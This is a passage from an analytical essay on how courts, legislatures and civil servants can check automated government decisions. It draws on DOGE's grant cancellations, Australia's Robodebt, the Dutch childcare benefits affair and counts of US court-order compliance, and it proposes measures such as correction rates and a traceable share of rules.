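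The grantees saw none of this. One version of the termination letter told them that their grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and materially failed to comply with its terms. DOGE had not found that any particular recipient had broken those terms. The letter did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. DOGE staff wrote the letters, sent them from addresses outside the agency, and typed in the name of NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. McDonald had tried to save some of the grants and did not know that DOGE had used ChatGPT.

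These letters gave reasons, but they fail the other four measures. Each was a form letter whose only detail specific to the grantee was an application number. No outsider could have used the stated reasons to work out which grants DOGE would keep. The letters also left out the real criterion for 1,057 of the grants, which McMahon found DOGE had cancelled solely because it had identified them as related to DEI.

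These facts came out only through a lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the record of its decision, none of which explained how the grants had been selected. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete, and the government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT. Scholarly associations and the Authors Guild could pursue such a case, but a student who had lost a visa probably could not. Other researchers can now use the evidence too. *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), by ACLS, one of the plaintiffs, points readers to the spreadsheets with the staff ratings and DOGE's review.

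On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that she permanently blocked the government from enforcing them. She also refused to treat ChatGPT and the government as separate actors. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation, so his override rate was zero as far as the evidence shows.

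The ruling does not settle whether thin reasons are unlawful in themselves, because McMahon did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to make reasoned decisions. That requirement still mattered because it was the basis for ordering a fuller record. The identical letters may also have helped the grantees. Earlier in the case, McMahon had extended temporary protection to the whole group partly because the government had treated them all the same way. If DOGE had used a language model to write 1,400 different letters, its lawyers could have argued that each grant needed separate consideration.

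### Rules written with AI

Agencies must also explain their general rules, which can affect millions of people at once. US agencies are now using AI to write regulations, according to an abstract by the law professor Bridget Dooling in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Dooling accepts that AI can legitimately help with this work. But agencies don't acknowledge using it for specific rules, and AI-generated text can go undetected, so people who want to challenge improper uses of AI don't know which rules to challenge.

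Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn agency actions associated with AI. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report from August, says several agencies are using or testing AI, particularly to manage public comments on proposed rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment. The legal worry is that agencies must show reasoned decision-making, but people generally cannot understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) also reports mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

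Agency staff can check how a tool classifies comments by reading a sample themselves, without understanding how the model works. Omissions from the tool's summary are a bigger problem. Ten thousand identical messages of opposition may contain less useful information than one letter from an engineer who has found a mistake in the agency's calculations, and a count of opinions would hide the difference. To test for omissions, lawyers could read 500 comments, mark every objection that needs an answer, and check how many appear in the tool's summary and in the agency's final explanation.

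The legal risk may also be smaller than the former officials suggest, at least for agencies that stay silent. A court can't overturn a rule for improper use of AI if nobody knows that the agency used it. In the humanities case, the evidence came out only because the judge found the government's first set of documents incomplete. Disclosing the use of AI gives an agency's opponents more to attack, so agencies have a reason not to disclose it. A requirement that applied to every agency, such as the dossier that Caputo proposes, would remove much of the advantage of staying silent. It would also give researchers a list of AI-assisted rules, so they could compare the explanations for those rules with the explanations for rules written without AI.

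## Measuring whether courts can still correct the executive

The humanities grantees won because they knew they had lost their grants, had associations willing to sue for them, and convinced a judge who could bind the government. Most people who receive an unlawful decision probably drop out long before a judge sees their case. Researchers can measure how well courts correct an agency by following a group of unlawful decisions through review and counting how many remain at each stage.

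### Six stages of review

The correction rate, the share of unlawful decisions that outside review puts right, is the product of six shares. Each share applies only to the decisions that got through the stage before it. The values in this table are invented:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Decisions left out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The law lets an independent court or tribunal review the decision | 0.90 | 90,000 |
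| The person learns of the decision and has some reason to doubt it | 0.50 | 45,000 |
| The person challenges it | 0.02 | 900 |
| The court or tribunal rules on the merits | 0.80 | 720 |
| The person wins relief | 0.50 | 360 |
| The agency complies | 0.95 | 342 |

The correction rate here is 0.342%, even though the agency obeys 95% of the orders against it. A 50% success rate for people who received unlawful decisions is plausible because judges miss some errors, particularly when they work from a record the agency compiled and must accept any finding supported by adequate evidence.

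In this example, an agency that obeyed every order would correct only 18 more decisions. Doubling the share of people who bring a challenge would correct another 342, as long as the later shares stayed the same. Worse compliance would still matter, since the total would fall from 342 to 180 if the agency obeyed only half of the orders.

Researchers would need two methods to estimate these shares. For the early stages, independent lawyers could identify the unlawful decisions in a random sample, and interviewers could ask the people affected what they knew and why they did or didn't act. But 1,000 unlawful decisions would include only about nine that anyone challenged and three that were corrected on review. That is too few to study the later stages, so for those researchers should read the files of everyone who sued, including those who lost.

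Settlements need a separate count because an agency can concede before the hearing, in which case the person gets the money but no court rules. In the table, 180 of the 900 challenges end without a ruling on the merits. If the agency conceded 100 of those, review would have corrected 442 decisions rather than 342. The people who settled are no worse off, but their cases produce no ruling that others can rely on.

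### One ruling and everyone else's case

A ruling can also help people who never sued. If d is the share of unlawful decisions that review corrects directly, and g is the share of the remaining ones that the agency corrects because of a ruling, then:

Total correction rate = d + (1 − d) × g

With d at 0.342% and g at 60%, about 60,100 of 100,000 decisions are corrected, compared with 342 when g is zero. So g can matter far more than any of the six stages. Shared software makes both extremes easier to reach, because the agency can either correct the program for everyone or pay only the people who win.

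Relief can also come too late. An agency can repay money with interest, but a person it has already deported may get little from a judgment that the deportation was unlawful. Researchers should report a second correction rate that counts only relief that arrived before the harm became permanent. If half of the 342 people had already lost a home or left the country, the second rate would be 171 in 100,000.

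### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme is probably the best-documented case of an automated program that kept running after independent reviewers had found it unlawful. Many Australian benefits depend on a person's fortnightly earnings. Justice Emilios Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the scheme instead took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the period those records covered.

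For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claim benefits in the other half while earning nothing. If the employer's tax record covered the whole year, the average would be A$500 a fortnight. The student would then appear to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, even though they had reported their income to the agency correctly each time.

The department asked people to explain such a discrepancy. If they did not reply, or the department rejected their explanation, it raised a debt and usually added a 10% fee on the assumption that they were at fault. It could then deduct money from their benefits, take their tax refunds or send debt collectors. Under the earlier system, officers had checked the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked employers for more information. Robodebt removed most of that work and left people to disprove the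 calculation, sometimes years after they had left the job.

The law allowed averaging only as a last resort in very rare circumstances. The department's own lawyers had warned in December 2014 that the method was inconsistent with the legislation. The government began a pilot in 2015 anyway and launched the online version in September 2016.

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts Robodebt's total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The scheme could raise 20,000 debts a week, about as many as officers had previously raised in a year. That must have been a peak rate, because the scheme would otherwise have reached its total in 40 weeks. Robodebt required no learned model, and Carney thinks it a stretch to call it automated decision-making at all, since the government had mostly taken an existing data match and removed the human investigators.

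### Hundreds of rulings that changed nothing

People with a Robodebt debt could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to decide the matter afresh after two reviews inside the department. The tribunal's first tier was free and informal. It held its hearings in private and did not publish its social security decisions. According to Kyrou, 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 questioned the use of averaging, and about 114 accepted it in the circumstances of the case. Carney counts around 210 that ruled the scheme unlawful.

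Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal, made one of those rulings in March 2017. He had ordered the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing, but it did not attend. Its written submissions did not answer two of the questions or address whether averaging was lawful. The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge the ruling but kept averaging. It did not mention the decision to the tribunal in later cases, and nobody told the department's most senior official about the rulings against it. Its justification was that some tribunal members had accepted the method.

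The department appealed none of the adverse decisions. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which usually published its decisions. In May 2018 the department received internal advice not to appeal one decision because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and could undermine the whole scheme.

An agency can have innocent reasons not to appeal. A second hearing over a debt of a few hundred dollars may cost more than the debt, and an agency that accepts it was wrong should not appeal. The May 2018 advice makes an innocent explanation hard to believe for Robodebt, but researchers will rarely find such a document. They could instead look for an agency that repeatedly loses on the same point, never appeals, and continues the practice anyway, which lawyers call nonacquiescence. The agency behind Robodebt did all three, and its own case records would have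 been enough to show it.

Carney was a participant, so he is not a neutral historian of the scheme, but on the main facts he agrees with the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023. The Commission found that the government kept using averaging until November 2019, when it announced it would no longer raise debts on that basis alone. The same month, the Federal Court found a Robodebt debt unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging.

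Individual review corrected at most 431 of 794,000 debts, or 0.054%, assuming one debt per decision. The total correction rate rose to nearly 100% once the government cancelled the averaged debts. Almost all of the correction therefore came from the effect of litigation on other people's cases, about three years after Carney's ruling. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had by then wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Courts can act faster than this, as Carney notes the High Court did in 1977, when it ruled within months against a comparable policy that had denied unemployment payments over the summer.

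### Conflicting official counts

Official sources differ on how many tribunal decisions went against averaging. Bill Shorten, as the responsible minister, told Parliament in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the tribunal had found averaging wrong in 424 cases. The Canberra Times and Kyrou both give the royal commission's figure as 431. The difference might come from a correction the commission made to its report four days after publishing it, or Shorten could have used a slightly different definition. The discrepancy hardly matters, because either figure is about 79% of the decisions.

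The totals for people affected differ much more, partly because they count different things:

- The Australian Government, in its response to the commission, lists 1,149,190 reviews across three phases of the scheme. A review did not always lead to a debt.
- The 794,000 figure counts debts, and one person could have several.
- The 526,000 figure counts people with debts.
- Shorten referred to 433,000 victims, according to The New Daily. This may be a narrower group, such as people whose debts relied on averaging, but both figures supposedly describe people whom the scheme wronged.
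- The 381,000 figure counts people from whom the government recovered money.

Debts are the best denominator for a correction rate because the tribunal reviewed debts. Carney calculates that about one in 2,000 debts reached external review, which fits the 431 adverse decisions but leaves out the 114 that accepted averaging. Counting both groups gives about one in 1,460. Even if the denominator is 433,000 people and each had only one case, about one in 800 reached the tribunal.

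### The 2024 reforms

In 2024 Australia replaced the tribunal with a new one, the Administrative Review Tribunal. Kyrou, who heads it, describes five changes that respond to Robodebt:

- The tribunal's leaders must look for systemic problems in its cases and report them to ministers and agencies.
- A panel of senior members can take cases that raise significant issues, and most other members must consider its rulings in similar cases.
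- The government revived the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that it had stopped funding in 2015. The council can investigate systemic problems.
- The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
- The tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law or have significant implications for policy.

Most of these reforms are meant to raise g, the share of other people's cases that a ruling changes. Kyrou is confident that together they would prevent a repeat of Robodebt, and thinks the tribunal would have acted on that scheme by March 2017. Carney agrees that they make it much harder to hide a ruling, but notes that a tribunal cannot spot a pattern in cases that never reach it. The reforms did little to shorten the long path to the tribunal. The government also rejected the commission's proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents,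 so the workings of a future scheme could stay hidden.

The early evidence is mixed. In 2024 a tribunal panel ruled that the department had apparently assigned some people's earnings to the wrong fortnights. The department suspended recovery of the affected debts, so this time a ruling did change what happened to people outside the case. The tribunal referred the matter to the council as its first systemic issue, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. It was also the responsible department, not the tribunal, that discovered, very late, that automated benefit cancellations had been inconsistent with the law since April 2022.

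Agencies now have three months to tell the council what they have done about a referral. Researchers can count how many reports arrive on time, but an agency could report promptly and fix nothing, so it is better to count how many of the affected decisions it reversed. British ministers refused to change Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, after a comparable finding about the timing of people's earnings, because rebuilding the system would cost too much. Large software systems may make this defense more common, since the cost of obeying a ruling depends partly on how the agency designed the software.

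### When an automated letter is not a decision

Review can fail at the first stage if the law does not recognize an automated output as a decision. In November 2014 an accountant asked the Australian Taxation Office to waive about A$335,000 in interest that Joseph Pintarich owed. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system sent a letter that the officer never read. In it, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich paid on time. In 2016 the office decided to waive only a small part of the interest and argued that the letter had not been a decision.

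All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that this payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them ruled for the tax office anyway. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), they held that a valid decision must include a mental process. The officer had not gone through one, because he had not meant to waive anything and believed he had no authority to do so. Accountants Daily reports that the system did not let him edit the text.

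Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that people can make decisions without explicit mental engagement, and that a decision can differ from what its maker intended. Nothing had warned Pintarich that the letter was a mistake. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, so the majority's view stood.

If a decision needs a mental process, a refusal that software produces without any human might not count as one, and the person refused would have nothing to challenge in court. Ng and O'Sullivan argue in *Deliberation and automation* for a more flexible and modern reading of the word "decision". The ruling is narrower than this worry suggests, because it concerned a letter sent by mistake, not a system that an agency had authorized to decide cases. It hurt Pintarich because he wanted the office to be bound by the letter, but someone fighting an automated debt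 might welcome the argument that nobody had validly decided that they owed it.

Legislatures can largely remove the doubt by stating in law that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Carney reports that the Australian government was considering a broader definition in 2024 and had not finished that work when he wrote.

Robodebt shows that an agency can exploit the definition of a decision without winning any court case. People needed a final decision before they could seek outside review, and Carney reports that the department deliberately refused to make one, or delayed it when people pressed. A count of formal decisions would miss everyone in that position. Researchers should start from every output that causes someone to lose money or status, then check how many led to a decision with a right of review and how long that took.

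### Whether agencies obey court orders

The last stage is usually the most visible. In the United States, several groups have counted how often the second Trump administration failed to obey courts, and their totals differ widely:

- Truthout summarizes a Washington Post analysis of 337 lawsuits. Judges had ruled against the administration in 165 of them, and officials faced accusations of defying or frustrating the court in 57, or about 35%.
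- Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP report on Trump administration's defiance of lower court orders* reports that district judges found violations in at least 31 lawsuits, besides more than 250 individual immigration cases.
- Pompilio (2026), in *1,444 Cases*, counts that many immigration cases in which the government did not follow an order. These are habeas corpus cases, in which detainees ask a judge to decide whether their detention is lawful.

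The Post counted accusations, some of which may be wrong, while the Associated Press counted violations that judges had found. Only the Post's figure has a denominator, so only it resembles a compliance rate. The immigration total is alarming, but the violation rate depends on the number of cases in which judges issued orders. The rate would be 14% if there were 10,000 such cases and 5% if there were 30,000.

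The count also depends on the unit, because Pompilio counts cases and a single case can contain several violated orders. In New Jersey alone, prosecutors admitted that the government had violated 72 orders in about two months, according to Reason (2026). Violations also vary in seriousness, from slightly late paperwork to deportations that a judge had forbidden, according to Lawfare, which publishes Pompilio's work. A useful compliance rate would report late filings separately from missed releases, because someone whose release papers reached the court a day late still got the benefit of the order, unlike someone the government deported.

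Partial compliance is the hardest to classify. Judge William Smith blocked the Department of Homeland Security from requiring states to help with immigration enforcement to get disaster funding. Fortune (2026) reports that the department kept the condition on some grants but worded it to apply only if a higher court overturned the order. Smith called this "ham-handed" and found that it flouted the order. The department could have argued that the condition had no effect while the order stood. Researchers could record both whether the agency did what the order required and whether states were as free to refuse to help as the judge intended.

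Agencies sometimes fail to comply with court orders without meaning to defy them. *Compliance with Court Orders* (2019), a law review article, points out that orders can strain an agency's money and staff, or force it to act on scientific knowledge it does not yet have. Judges who demand progress reports can sometimes tell whether an agency missed a deadline while hiring people to meet it or had decided not to try, and researchers can use the same reports.

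Enforcement is a separate weakness. In the Post's analysis, no judge had yet used punitive orders to force compliance. This may be because the US Marshals, who would carry out such orders, answer to the executive. By April 2026, however, a Minnesota judge had held a Justice Department attorney in contempt.

Higher courts can also lawfully take relief away. Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity’s Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* notes that the Supreme Court has consistently granted the administration interim relief. An agency that relies on such a ruling has not disobeyed a court, but the person who won in the lower court may go months without relief. Researchers should count these cases as relief that a court suspended, because the judiciary made that choice.

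### Coding how the executive behaves in court

A wider study, *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and colleagues, 2026), looks at the government's conduct throughout a case. American courts have traditionally applied a "presumption of regularity", assuming that officials have done their duties properly unless somebody shows otherwise. The study collects cases since January 2025 in which that assumption broke down, and sorts them into noncompliance with orders, judges' distrust of what the government told them, and findings that agencies acted arbitrarily. The number of noncompliance cases rose from 16 in September 2025 to 26 that November. By March 2026 there were 90 cases of distrust, according to Just Security.

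Adding the three counts together would hide their different implications for the balance of power. Noncompliance means that a court ruled and the executive did not follow the ruling. A finding of arbitrary action usually means that the court could still identify the problem and strike the action down, so a rising count is partly a sign that courts are working. Distrust is ambiguous because judges lose an easy source of reliable information when they cannot believe government lawyers, but they also examine the government's actions more closely once they stop giving it the benefit of the doubt.

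In *Federal Judges Chastise Trump’s Justice Department for “Unlawful,” “Unethical” and “Unseemly” Conduct*, McSwane, Rebala and Astudillo (2026) found similar frustration among judges nominated by presidents of both parties, including a Trump appointee in Rhode Island. This weakens the objection that the counts mostly reflect judges who dislike the president. But they reviewed cases in which judges had criticized the government, so their work cannot show how common such criticism is.

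None of this measures AI's role. The study by Goodman and colleagues does not sort cases by whether software made or shaped the decision, and cases in every category could arise without any software. Meanwhile, Robodebt might barely have appeared in the noncompliance category, because the department's main failure was to keep using the method on everyone who had not won a case.

A version suited to automated government would also record whether software determined the outcome in each case, whether the agency changed the software after losing, and how many decisions about other people the agency then reopened. Researchers could then compare these changes with what the agency did after losing cases over decisions that officials had made by hand.

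### AI that helps people challenge decisions

AI could also strengthen review. The challenge stage has the most room to improve, and language models can explain a refusal letter, find the deadline and draft an appeal for someone who can't afford a lawyer. If such help raised the share of people who challenge unlawful decisions from 2% to 6%, the total in the first table would rise from 342 to 1,026.

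Courts would then receive many more cases, including weak ones from people who had been lawfully refused. Some filings would probably cite nonexistent precedents, which judges and their staff would have to check. If the share of challenges that get a ruling on the merits fell from 80% to 40%, the total would be 513, still higher than before. The share would have to fall below about 27% for the extra challenges to leave people worse off overall. Delay could do harm before the share fell that far, because a longer queue means that more relief arrives too late.

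Judges could use AI to keep up, for instance by summarizing long records or finding similar cases. This might raise the share of cases that get a ruling, but summaries that leave out decisive evidence, such as a medical report, would lower the share of people with valid claims who win. Courts could test for this by giving judges files from closed cases, with and without the tool, and having a panel that has read the full files check the results. They should be especially careful if the agency used the same model to make its decision, since the model could overlook the same fact both times.

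To see which effect is larger, researchers could compare how many people without lawyers file, get a ruling and win, and how long rulings take, before and after such tools became common. A rise in filings alone would not show that courts were correcting more decisions.

AI is already helping people monitor the executive. Pompilio's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* describes a project that used Anthropic's Claude to write programs that searched every federal docket available on CourtListener, an online archive of court records. That was more dockets than most organizations could have paid people to read. Human analysts then examined each search result and included a case only if they concluded that a judge had found a violation.

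Better searching also makes trends harder to interpret. Lawfare's first list, in April 2026, had 300 cases. Four days later Pompilio had found at least 56 more, and by December the total was 1,444. Four days is too short for that many new violations, so the first increase came from finding cases that already existed, and some of the later rise probably did too. To measure a change in compliance, researchers would have to run the same search over every month and divide the number of cases found by the number of cases with orders.

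A similar search might have exposed Robodebt much earlier. Nobody had tagged the tribunal's Robodebt cases, so identifying them for the royal commission meant searching debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings, which Carney reports took vast departmental resources. Even simple software could find such runs quickly, and a tribunal that ran it every month could have seen that hundreds of separate complaints had the same cause.

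## Measuring control by legislatures and by civil servants

A court usually decides one person's case, but a legislature can change the rule for everyone by amending the statute. An amendment has little effect, however, if the agency's software applies a different rule. Researchers can check this by tracing one rule from the statute into the software and recording who made a choice at each step.

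### From statute to software

Suppose a statute denies heating aid to households with more than $10,000 in savings. This table follows the limit through an invented agency:

| Step | Who decides | What they decide | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Households with more than $10,000 in savings do not qualify | The text, the debate and the votes |
| Regulation | A minister or agency head | Half of a joint account counts as the applicant's savings | The text, often after a public consultation |
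| Specification | Policy staff and a contractor's analysts | The system uses the highest balance of the past 12 months | Often nothing |
| Code or prompt | Programmers, or whoever writes a language model's instructions | A missing bank record counts as a balance above the limit | Often nothing |
| Model update | A vendor or technical team | A new version starts to treat gifts from relatives as savings | Perhaps a version number |

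The legislature made only one of these five choices. It could not have made all five, because no statute can cover every missing bank record. But using the highest balance of the past year would exclude a family that sold its car in the spring and has since spent the money. Legislators who voted for the limit may not have wanted this exclusion, and they might never see the document that caused it.

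The model update is the hardest step to trace because nobody has to make a decision about savings. A vendor might release a new version that reads scanned documents better, without knowing that any agency uses it for heating aid. The agency could detect any change by running 1,000 old files through both versions before switching. If 30 outcomes differed, the update would have changed the rule applied in practice for about 3% of households. Caputo's proposed trigger for new legal process would depend on somebody making this comparison.

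Researchers can summarize the whole path with two figures. The first is the traceable share, the share of operative rules that a published legal text contains. To estimate it, a researcher would list every condition in the specification, code, settings and prompts, and have two lawyers independently look for the source of each. If they find a source for 150 of 200 rules, the share is 75%. But one of the other 50 rules might cause 40% of all refusals, so it is better to weight each rule by the refusals it produces. A learned model has no list of conditions, so researchers could count it as a single untraceable rule, weighted by the number of decisions it settles.

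The other figure is the share of changes that an agency makes without a vote, a published regulation or a consultation. Suppose the heating software changed 60 times last year, and 48 of the changes were repairs that left every outcome the same. If only three of the other 12 followed a published legal change, the agency made 75% of the changes that affected outcomes without public process. Including the repairs would raise the figure to 95% and overstate how much policy the agency made on its own.

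A public process gives legislators warning of a rule that an agency is planning, but it doesn't give them control by itself, since the agency can consult everyone and still adopt a rule that legislators dislike. Caputo cites an argument by the scholars Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast that administrative procedures help elected politicians control agencies that know more than they do. When an agency changes a threshold without announcing it, legislators lose the chance to object before the change affects anyone.

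### One threshold, two results

Automation can move power toward the legislature or away from it, even when front-line officials lose the same amount of discretion. Suppose a statute sets a savings limit of $10,000 for heating aid. One thousand applicants have between $8,000 and $10,000 and qualify, and another 1,000 have between $10,000 and $12,000 and don't. Local officials used to decide these cases by hand, with some mistakes and unauthorized exceptions. The agency then replaces them with software. In one version, the software applies the statute's limit. In the other, the finance ministry wants to save money and tells the technical team to refuse anyone with more than $8,000, calling the difference a "safety margin" for outdated bank data.

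| | Local officials | Software with the $10,000 limit | Software with the $8,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying households that receive aid | 900 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Other households that the agency refuses | 800 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Outcomes that follow the statute | 85% | 100% | 50% |

With the $10,000 limit, the legislature gains power at the expense of local officials. If the legislature raises the limit to $12,000, the agency can change one number and another 1,000 households will qualify. With the $8,000 limit, the central executive gains power over both the officials and the legislature, much as Rozenshtein predicts. The override rate is zero in both versions, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

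Researchers need to know how many outcomes follow the statute and what causes the software's threshold to change. They could count the days between an amendment and the matching change in the software, and count the software changes made without an amendment.

Software can apply a statute's numerical limit perfectly and still depart from what the legislature enacted, if the law also lets officials waive the limit in cases of hardship and the software never grants a waiver. Comparing the number of waivers before and after automation would reveal this. This doesn't mean that every program should give officials more discretion. Ranchordas (2024), in *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, notes that appeals for more individual treatment conflict with consistency, efficiency and the rule of law, and argues that tailor-made solutions should remain exceptional. A legislature can write exceptions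 into the statute, or it can decide to leave them out, as the Dutch parliament did in 2005.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the state paid part of parents' childcare costs in advance, based on an estimate, and checked the details later. Parents had to pay the rest and prove that they had. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) explains how this became a national scandal. The commission advises European governments on constitutional law, and the speaker of the Dutch lower house had asked it why the checks on power had worked so poorly.

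The tax administration, which ran the scheme, took an "all or nothing" approach. A parent who could not prove part of a year's costs had to repay the whole year's allowance, even if the parent had acted in good faith. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered 80%, and a parent could document only €9,500. Under a proportional rule, the allowance would fall from €8,000 to €7,600 and the parent would repay €400. The tax administration would instead reclaim all €8,000. It could reclaim allowances going back five years, and some families owed around €30,000 for a single year.

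In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications was used from 2011 to flag suspicious ones for checks. Citizenship was among its many indicators, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of citizenship discriminatory and unlawful. But the most damaging choice in the affair was the repayment rule, which came from officials' ordinary interpretation of the law and which software helped to apply on a larger scale.

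The affair is a hard test for the traceable share. Under the statute, a parent "shall owe the entire amount of the recovery", but this wording did not specify how much of the allowance the agency had to recover in the first place. In 2009 the government's own lawyer had advised a lower allowance and an individual assessment for parents who had not paid their share. The Venice Commission concluded that the law had not required the tax administration's strict reading. But the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019, so two careful lawyers in 2015 would probably have marked the rule as traceable.

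A better version of the measure would sort rules into three groups: those the text requires, those that follow from one of several readings the text allows, and those with no basis in the text. The repayment rule belongs in the second group. An agency can gain power through rules in that group without obviously breaking the law, so legislators should see a list of them.

The Dutch parliament shared responsibility with the executive. The advisory division of the Council of State had warned against passing the law without a hardship clause. Parliament passed it with a clause too narrow to be practical, and the commission found that the legislature had deliberately left officials little discretion. Parliament fixed this only in 2020. Analysts might therefore have blamed Parliament for nearly everything if they compared outcomes with the statute alone, or missed its part if they looked only at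 the tax administration's instructions.

### Whether legislators get answers

The number of days ministers take to answer questions from members of parliament is easier to compare between countries than the share they answer on time, because deadlines vary and some parliaments set none. Dutch ministers have three weeks to answer, or six if they can justify the extra time. The Venice Commission cites a 2007 survey in which 58 of 88 national parliaments set a deadline, ranging from 3 days in Ireland to 60 in Australia.

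Even counting the days a ministry takes to answer a request can miss the most important delays. In 2017 the tax administration's chief legal adviser wrote a memo about serious problems in the childcare scheme. Officials left it out of the factsheets they prepared for the responsible minister in 2019. Parliament specifically asked for the memo and received a copy without the most important passages in October 2020, then the full text that December. An ordinary count would show an answered request and a two-month delay for the missing passages. But Parliament had gone without the memo for about three years, mostly because it didn't know to ask for it.

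For each important document, researchers should therefore measure the time since an official wrote it as well as the time since a legislator requested it. They should also grade answers for completeness once the full file becomes public. In the Dutch case, the government often withheld internal discussions because it said they contained officials' personal opinions. People the commission interviewed said the constitutional right to information was not enforceable in court. They also described a habit of leaving no paper trail, which can let a ministry answer every request for documents promptly because it has few to provide.

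Lack of information was only part of the problem. Parliament learned in September 2014 that parents were making large repayments. In August 2017 the national ombudsman reported on the harsh treatment of 232 families, but only a few members pursued the matter before 2019. The commission's interviewees blamed coalition politics, in which governments often have tight majorities and parties strongly discourage their members from criticizing ministers. Thirty of the 150 members of the lower house could force a debate, but a committee hearing needed a majority. The commission suggested extending the 30-member rule to hearings and investigations.

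This suggests also measuring the time from a credible warning to a hearing, an inquiry or an amendment. Nearly six years passed between the 2014 warning and the new hardship law. Researchers could also record the share of oversight actions that members of the governing parties start. If that share is close to zero, giving Parliament better information about the software may change very little.

A parliamentary inquiry reported in 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021), a press release, says that the failures involved all branches but that the rule-of-law mechanisms eventually worked. Verfassungsblog's *Grinding the Orange Axe* (2021) criticizes the opinion as evasive. A scale that rated only the final result would probably give the Netherlands a high score, even though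 a decade passed between the government lawyer's advice and the court's change of course, and families had to pay in the meantime.

### Who can examine the software

Legislators can also ask technical experts to examine a system. The Dutch risk model had been running for about nine years when the data protection authority published its findings. Researchers could record the share of important systems that a body outside the executive has audited, and the time from launch to the first audit. They should also check what the auditors could see, because an audit of a policy document reveals less than a test of the system. The Venice Commission recommended that governments keep anonymized training data so that others can look for bias later.

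A small technical staff will soon fall behind. The US government has 445 high-impact uses of AI. If one reviewer needs about three weeks for each system, they might cover 15 a year. A congressional team of six would cover 90 a year and need almost five years to review them all. By then, agencies would probably have changed many of the systems. Congress could choose the 50 systems that affect the most people, but it would need reliable figures from the agencies to pick them.

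European parliaments have few AI specialists. In early 2026, COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report* surveyed EU parliaments on behalf of their EU affairs committees. Of the 36 chambers that answered, ten had a dedicated AI team, 15 had assigned AI work to an existing department, and eight had no staff assigned to it. Of the 25 chambers that described what these staff do, 22 said the staff develop or coordinate tools for parliamentary work, but only 12 said they advise members or committees on AI. Seven chambers named a lack of technical expertise as a main obstacle.

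*Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), from the IPU, the global association of national parliaments, gives a preliminary figure of 88% for the share of legislatures that use AI. It adds that staff and members often use AI informally without declaring it, and that very few parliaments have created dedicated AI jobs. Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, reports that the final survey covered 118 chambers in 89 countries and found accountability for parliaments' own use of AI "largely unaddressed".

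These figures are weak evidence of power over the executive, because a parliament that uses AI to transcribe its debates counts the same as one that uses it to check a ministry's cost estimates. In the COSAC survey, 18 chambers used AI to draft or summarize documents and 16 used it for research, but only five used it to analyze legislative proposals. Digital Watch's *IPU webinar explores parliamentary action on AI* reports that more than 60 national parliaments have taken action on AI, but that total combines reviews of legislation, oversight inquiries and training courses.

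The contrast is starker in the Netherlands, where the tax administration had a machine-learning model in 2011. About 15 years later, the lower house told COSAC that it had adopted no AI tools and had trained neither its members nor its staff to use them. The upper house had an AI team and had run a pilot in which nearly half of its employees took part. Still, exposing the childcare affair took documents and lower-house members willing to demand them, not AI.

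Researchers don't yet know which branch gains more from AI. Bromo, Gambacciani and Pinto, in *Call for Papers on Artificial Intelligence in Parliament*, leave the question open and suggest that AI may reduce the imbalance of resources between parliaments and governments. Researchers could test this by choosing a task that both branches perform, such as estimating the cost of a new benefit, and checking whether legislative staff finish sooner, or find more mistakes in the ministry's figures, once they have AI tools. AI could also compare an agency's code with the statute, which would make the traceable share much easier to calculate. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an AI auditor could examine the executive's secret software without revealing sensitive information.

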